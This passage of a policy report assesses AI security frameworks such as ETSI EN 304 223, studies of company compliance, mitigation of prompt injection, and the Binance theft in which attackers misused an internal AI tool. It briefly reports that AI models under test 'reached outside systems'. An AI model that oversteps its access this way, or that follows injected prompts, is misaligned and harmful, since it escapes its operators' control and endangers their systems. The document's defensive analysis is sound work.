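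The case for mandatory security is strongest for the few companies whose models could endanger the public if stolen. They can afford the work, and their customers can't protect the weights for them. Reporting requirements would help, but a report made 72 hours after a theft can't recover the weights, so these companies also need a mandatory minimum level of protection. Section 1513 lets the Pentagon set one for its suppliers, and Congress could start by giving the Pentagon a deadline to do so.

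Data protection law already requires an ordinary company with a chatbot to protect its customers' records, and regulators can use the frameworks to judge whether it did, so a new AI security law is probably unnecessary for such companies. A general law that made all 72 provisions of EN 304 223 compulsory would mostly produce paperwork. Lawmakers who wanted to go further could start with the few duties that anyone can check, as the UK did with smart home devices. They could also require suppliers to give customers their security test results.

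## Do organisations follow the frameworks, and are they safer for it?

Public evidence that organisations follow AI security frameworks is patchy, and evidence that following them prevents attacks is weaker. Researchers scored 16 AI companies on their promises to the White House and found public proof for only about half of what the companies had promised, and for much less of what they had promised about protecting model weights. Other researchers have found many gaps in published AI standards, but they counted gaps in the documents, not how often organisations that use the standards are hacked.

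### Support is not use

The 80% support in the UK consultation does not show that organisations use the UK Code. The consultation closed five months before the government published the final Code, so no respondent could have been following it yet. The figure also comes from at most about 98 respondents, who chose to reply, and some may have liked the Code for reasons unrelated to using it. For example, a consultancy might welcome a code that its clients would pay for help with.

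CoSAI's 40 or more partners don't show much use either, since a company can join to influence the papers and never apply them.

Organisations that follow a voluntary framework are hard to count because they don't have to register. The furniture retailer's security team might limit the chatbot's database login out of habit, without having opened the Joint Guidelines, and truthfully answer "none" when surveyed about which framework it follows. Another retailer might name three frameworks because a manager once downloaded them. Researchers would learn more by asking whether the company attacked the current version of its chatbot before release, and by asking to see the test record. Who pays for the survey also matters, because a firm that sells security products benefits if the answers look alarming.

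### How AI companies scored on their promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that companies had kept their commitments instead of asking them. Fifteen companies made eight commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments aren't a security framework, and some cover other subjects such as watermarking, but several resemble provisions in EN 304 223.

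The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's wording. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, giving a point only if the company's public documents up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76%), and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. The table gives the average scores for the commitments closest to AI security, alongside the nearest provision in EN 304 223 for each.

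| Commitment | Average score | Nearest provision in EN 304 223 |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | "Proportionate protections" for confidential weights (5.2.1-4.2) |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | A published vulnerability disclosure policy (5.2.2-4) |
| Red teaming, inside and outside the company | 35% | Security testing before release (5.2.5-1) |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% | Warning System Operators about unresolved threats (5.1.3-2) |
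| Reporting publicly on models' abilities and limits | 64% | Guidance for End-users on limitations (5.3.1-2.1) |

Wang and colleagues give two average scores for protecting model weights, 17% in their summary and 23% in their detailed results. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which scores zero in one and 100% in the other. Either average is the lowest among the eight commitments, and at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero for protecting weights.

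A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence, not that they found bad security. The companies never promised to publish what they did, except under the commitment on public reporting. Only one or two companies (again depending on Palantir) earned the point for a programme to detect insider threats, but the result would be the same if all 16 had such a programme and only those one or two described it. Companies also have a good reason not to publish everything about how they guard their weights. But Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company satisfied each of the three indicators on weights, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

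Some low scores also reflect commitments that didn't suit the company. The White House asked much the same of every company, including several that mostly don't develop models. Meta scored zero on weights, but it gives away the weights of its main models, although it still has to protect them until release.

A high score does not prove good security either. OpenAI and Anthropic each scored 67% on model weight security, among the highest in the study. But the *Financial Times* reported in 2026 that security reviews had placed both companies at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels. A company can truthfully publish that it restricts access to its weights and still be unable to keep out a foreign intelligence service.

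The study can't show whether the promises changed anyone's behaviour, because it has no scores from before the companies made them. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting their models' capabilities, which they would probably have done anyway to attract customers. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten. The forum may have helped its members comply, since it publishes technical reports partly for that purpose. But its members are also large model developers. They have more staff to write documents, and the commitments fit their business.

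An earlier review by *MIT Technology Review* had broadly similar findings. One year after the first promises, the magazine asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. Their replies contained more evidence of red teaming and watermarking than of sharing information or rewarding outside researchers.

Wang and colleagues sometimes disagreed with companies that claimed success. Salesforce, for instance, cited its programme that rewards people for reporting flaws, but earned no point because it didn't specify that the programme covered its AI systems. The researchers recommend that future commitments state what evidence would be enough, fit each company's role, and require regular public reports.

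ETSI already does fairly well on the second recommendation, because EN 304 223 assigns duties by role. It does badly on the third, because organisations can conform to the standard while publishing very little. ETSI could require Developers to publish the date of their latest security test and who ran it. Customers could then see which suppliers had last tested their models two years ago, and the information would barely help attackers.

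### Gaps in the standards themselves

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) examines whether a company could follow an AI standard exactly and still have security weaknesses. Five researchers read three documents line by line: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the AI and data protection toolkit from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and ALTAI, an EU checklist for trustworthy AI. They recorded each passage that could weaken security if an organisation applied it as written, and rated its risk by likelihood and severity. Four industry experts then reviewed some of these concerns.

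The researchers found 136 concerns, 78 of them in NIST's framework. Many were about vague wording. For example, NIST refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them, and ETSI similarly asks for a "thorough" assessment. Anyone revising these documents can use the list to find the passages that need work.

The paper's main percentages are much less useful. The researchers picked out the passages they considered flawed in each document, then calculated the share of those flaws that they rated as high risk or worse. That share was 69% for NIST's framework, 75% for ALTAI and 80% for the ICO's toolkit. The paper describes these figures as the share of identified risks left unaddressed, but they don't reflect how many flaws a document has. A document with two flaws, both serious, would score 100%, while one with 100 flaws, 50 of them serious, would score 50% and look better.

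The paper's numbers are also inconsistent. It gives NIST's score as 69% in one part and 56% in another, while its count of 49 serious concerns out of 78 gives 63%. The same calculation gives 63% for the ICO's toolkit and 61% for ALTAI, both well below the published figures.

The experts checked only some of the concerns, to keep the survey to about an hour, and rejected 12 of those. The researchers acknowledge that two of the three documents are mainly about privacy and ethics, but argue that organisations use them as security guides anyway. They also illustrate the gaps in NIST's framework, published in 2023, with a 2015 data breach at the health insurer Anthem and a 2017 leak at the internet company Cloudflare. Neither company could have been following the framework at the time, so these cases don't show how well it works.

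FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from a US policy group, finds more technical gaps. Monitoring tools designed for office networks may not cope with the volume of data in an AI data centre. Containing an intruder can mean stopping a training run, so the security team has to weigh the danger against the lost computing time. Outside classified sites, data centre standards rarely include strong enough measures against spies who pick up the signals that equipment gives off. FAI recommends adding AI measures to a proven set of controls until there is a dedicated standard. NIST is doing roughly this with its overlays.

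Gekker and colleagues warn more generally that standards can lead to compliance without meaningful security. They want standards bodies to base requirements on how AI systems work and to stay in contact with the operational teams that encounter new attacks. This would help keep standards current, but researchers would still need to test whether the companies that follow them are safer.

### How to find out whether compliance works

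Neither Wang and colleagues nor *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* compares incidents at organisations that follow a framework with incidents at those that don't. That comparison would be the most useful evidence for a company deciding whether to spend money on one, but it is hard to make fairly.

It is hard to measure whether frameworks reduce incidents, partly because good security also makes incidents easier to notice. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 companies that ignore a framework suffer a serious AI incident each year, and that following it cuts the number to 10. The followers keep good logs and notice 9 of their 10 incidents, while the others notice only 8 of their 20. A survey would then find slightly more incidents among the followers, even though they actually had half as many.

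Serious incidents are also fairly rare in this example. Even if every company noticed every incident, researchers would need about 2,300 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the yearly incident rate from 2% to 1%. The groups would probably differ in other ways too. A company that follows EN 304 223 is likely to have a bigger security budget, which might protect it even without the standard. It may also be a more attractive target.

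EN 304 223 is also barely a year old. It has no published method for checking conformance, so researchers would have to devise their own test of whether an organisation follows it.

Attacking the systems with permission would be quicker. If the same testers could hijack half of the ordinary chatbots but only a quarter of those built to the standard, about 55 chatbots in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To separate the effect of the standard from the effect of money, researchers could offer free help with EN 304 223 to a random half of the companies that wanted it, and test all of them six months later.

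Such an experiment would measure resistance to particular attacks, which is narrower than overall security. In *On AI Security*, Schneier recommends a report arguing that benchmarks can't establish whether an AI system is secure, because security emerges from the whole system. According to the report's summary, software security had the same problem, and over 30 years specialists moved from attacking finished programs to analysing their code and design, and then to standards based on how a company works.

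The AI frameworks mostly take this last approach too. This is reasonable when nobody can measure security directly, but it means a company's conformance is mainly evidence of the work it has done. An experiment with real attacks would at least show whether that work makes any difference to an attacker.

### What "mitigation" means for prompt injection

Prompt injection limits what any framework can achieve, because it may never be fully preventable. The NCSC's David C advises developers to reduce how often attacks succeed and how much damage they do. If the remaining risk is too high for the system, a language model may be the wrong tool.

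ETSI's standard EN 304 223 refers to mitigation several times. For example, an organisation deciding whether to create an AI system must document the security risks and its "mitigation strategies". For prompt injection, mitigation can only mean reducing the risk. A company can therefore conform fully and still suffer a successful attack, so an attack doesn't prove that the company ignored the standard.

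A filter that blocks most injected prompts may still reduce the risk very little. If it has a 95% chance of blocking each attempt, independently of the others, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who makes 100 has a 99% chance. A real attacker may do better by learning from each failure. David C advises buyers to beware of any product whose maker claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

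Attackers usually have to refine their method over repeated attempts, which gives the defender a chance to notice them. David C therefore recommends watching for failed tool calls, which can reveal an attack early. For example, a chatbot that suddenly makes 40 rejected requests for other customers' orders deserves attention even though it hasn't leaked anything yet.

David C suggests estimating the possible damage by assuming that the attacker can directly use every tool the model has. The furniture retailer could list its chatbot's tools and consider what a stranger could do with each one. A tool that looks up only the logged-in customer's own orders passes this test easily. One that sends refunds of any size to any account fails, and the retailer should remove it or have an employee approve each refund.

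This test is better than asking whether the company has "mitigated" prompt injection, because the company must consider how much it could lose. It can also lead the company to abandon the project, which ETSI never expressly requires. ETSI rightly places its assessment before the decision to build, but a company determined to have a chatbot can list a few filters as its mitigation strategy and proceed.

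SQL injection is a discouraging precedent. Researchers described it in the 1990s, but David C puts the peak of the attacks around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL databases and few had protected themselves. Better defaults made the attacks rare only after a decade of break-ins. David C fears a similar wave as companies add generative AI to most of their applications. Web developers at least had a reliable fix once they took the problem seriously.

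### The theft from Binance

Several times in 2026, AI models being tested at companies that had helped write security guidance reached outside systems, so knowing the guidance well doesn't guarantee control. In the October theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, by contrast, outside attackers used the exchange's own AI tool against it.

*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's incident report. In June, an engineer on the team that manages Binance's wallets downloaded a compromised developer tool found through a search engine. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials. But the attackers had already learned what the engineer worked on and with whom.

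In September they approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. Someone posing as a project director at an invented company arranged several interviews, including a video call with its supposed chief executive, and then asked the engineer to download a coding test that contained malware.

On 20 October the attackers used the infected computer and an internal AI tool to take control of the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises payments from Binance's wallets. Within four minutes they had taken 233 million XRP, and then moved on to bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies.

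Makhana Mornings' *Binance's incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) reports that the theft affected about $6.34 billion in assets. Binance says $2.85 billion of this had been frozen or intercepted by 3 November. The article adds that Binance's report does not establish that an AI planned or carried out the theft on its own. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argues that Binance's AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

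Under EN 304 223, Binance would be the System Operator of the internal tool, and also a Developer if it built or adapted the tool. The table matches the known facts to the most relevant provisions.

| What happened | Relevant provision | What would need to be known |
|---|---|---|
| Two engineers downloaded malicious files | Security training that includes AI (5.1.1-1) | Whether the training covered fake job offers, which aren't specific to AI |
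| The first file was a compromised developer tool | Secure supply chain for AI development (5.2.3-1) | Whether the engineer used it for AI work; if not, the provision doesn't apply |
| Attackers used the AI tool to reach other developers' systems | Only the permissions the AI system needs, with a risk assessment (5.1.2-6) | What the tool could access, and why |
| An infected computer gave the attackers a way to use the tool | Evaluation of access controls (5.2.2-1) | What checks the tool made before acting on a request |
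| Nine days passed before the theft | Logging (5.4.2-1) and, as a recommendation, analysis of the logs (5.4.2-2) | Whether the logs showed anything odd, and whether anyone looked |
| Binance had to contain the attack and recover | Tested incident and recovery plans for AI systems (5.2.2-5) | Whether the plans covered misuse of this tool |

ETSI's provision on permissions looks the most relevant. Binance failed to meet it if the tool could change other developers' systems without needing to. But Constantin doesn't explain what the tool was for or how the attackers misused it. An internal tool that helps engineers manage their computers might need this access, in which case Binance could have met the provision and still been robbed.

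Log analysis might also have helped, because an employee who reviewed the tool's activity each morning would have had about nine chances to spot something wrong before the theft. A daily review could not have stopped the theft once it began, because the attackers took the XRP in four minutes.

Training looks less promising, because an engineer privately looking for another job is unlikely to ask the employer's security team whether a coding test is safe. A rule against running outside code on computers that can reach the wallets would be more reliable, especially if Binance enforced it with software. But such a rule is ordinary cybersecurity, which ETSI's AI standard mostly leaves to other documents.

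Even if Binance broke one of these provisions, following it might not have prevented the theft. The attackers spent five months on the operation and changed targets when Binance caught them the first time. If the AI tool had been locked down, they might have stolen a developer's password or tricked a third engineer. They also completed the theft by using stolen credentials and a malicious script against a payment service that isn't known to have used AI.

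Gekker and colleagues' warning about isolated controls applies here. The engineer's computer, the AI tool and the payment service could each have passed a separate inspection even though an attacker could move from one to the next. An organisation that checks itself against EN 304 223 line by line could easily miss such a route, so its threat model should follow an attacker across systems.

One theft would be poor evidence of whether the standard works, even if every detail were public. Suppose 900 out of 1,000 companies follow a standard that halves their yearly risk of a serious attack from 2% to 1%. On average, nine followers and two of the other companies will suffer an attack each year, so most victims will be followers even though the standard works. If only a few companies followed it, most victims would be non-followers even if the standard were useless. To judge the standard, researchers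 would also need to know how many companies of each kind were not attacked.

Binance has since rebuilt its systems and withdrawn the affected engineers' credentials, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026). Binance's account of the theft is still preliminary and subject to independent review. If the reviewers publish what the AI tool had permission to do on 20 October, other companies could check in an afternoon whether their own internal tools have similar access, without waiting for proof that the standard works.
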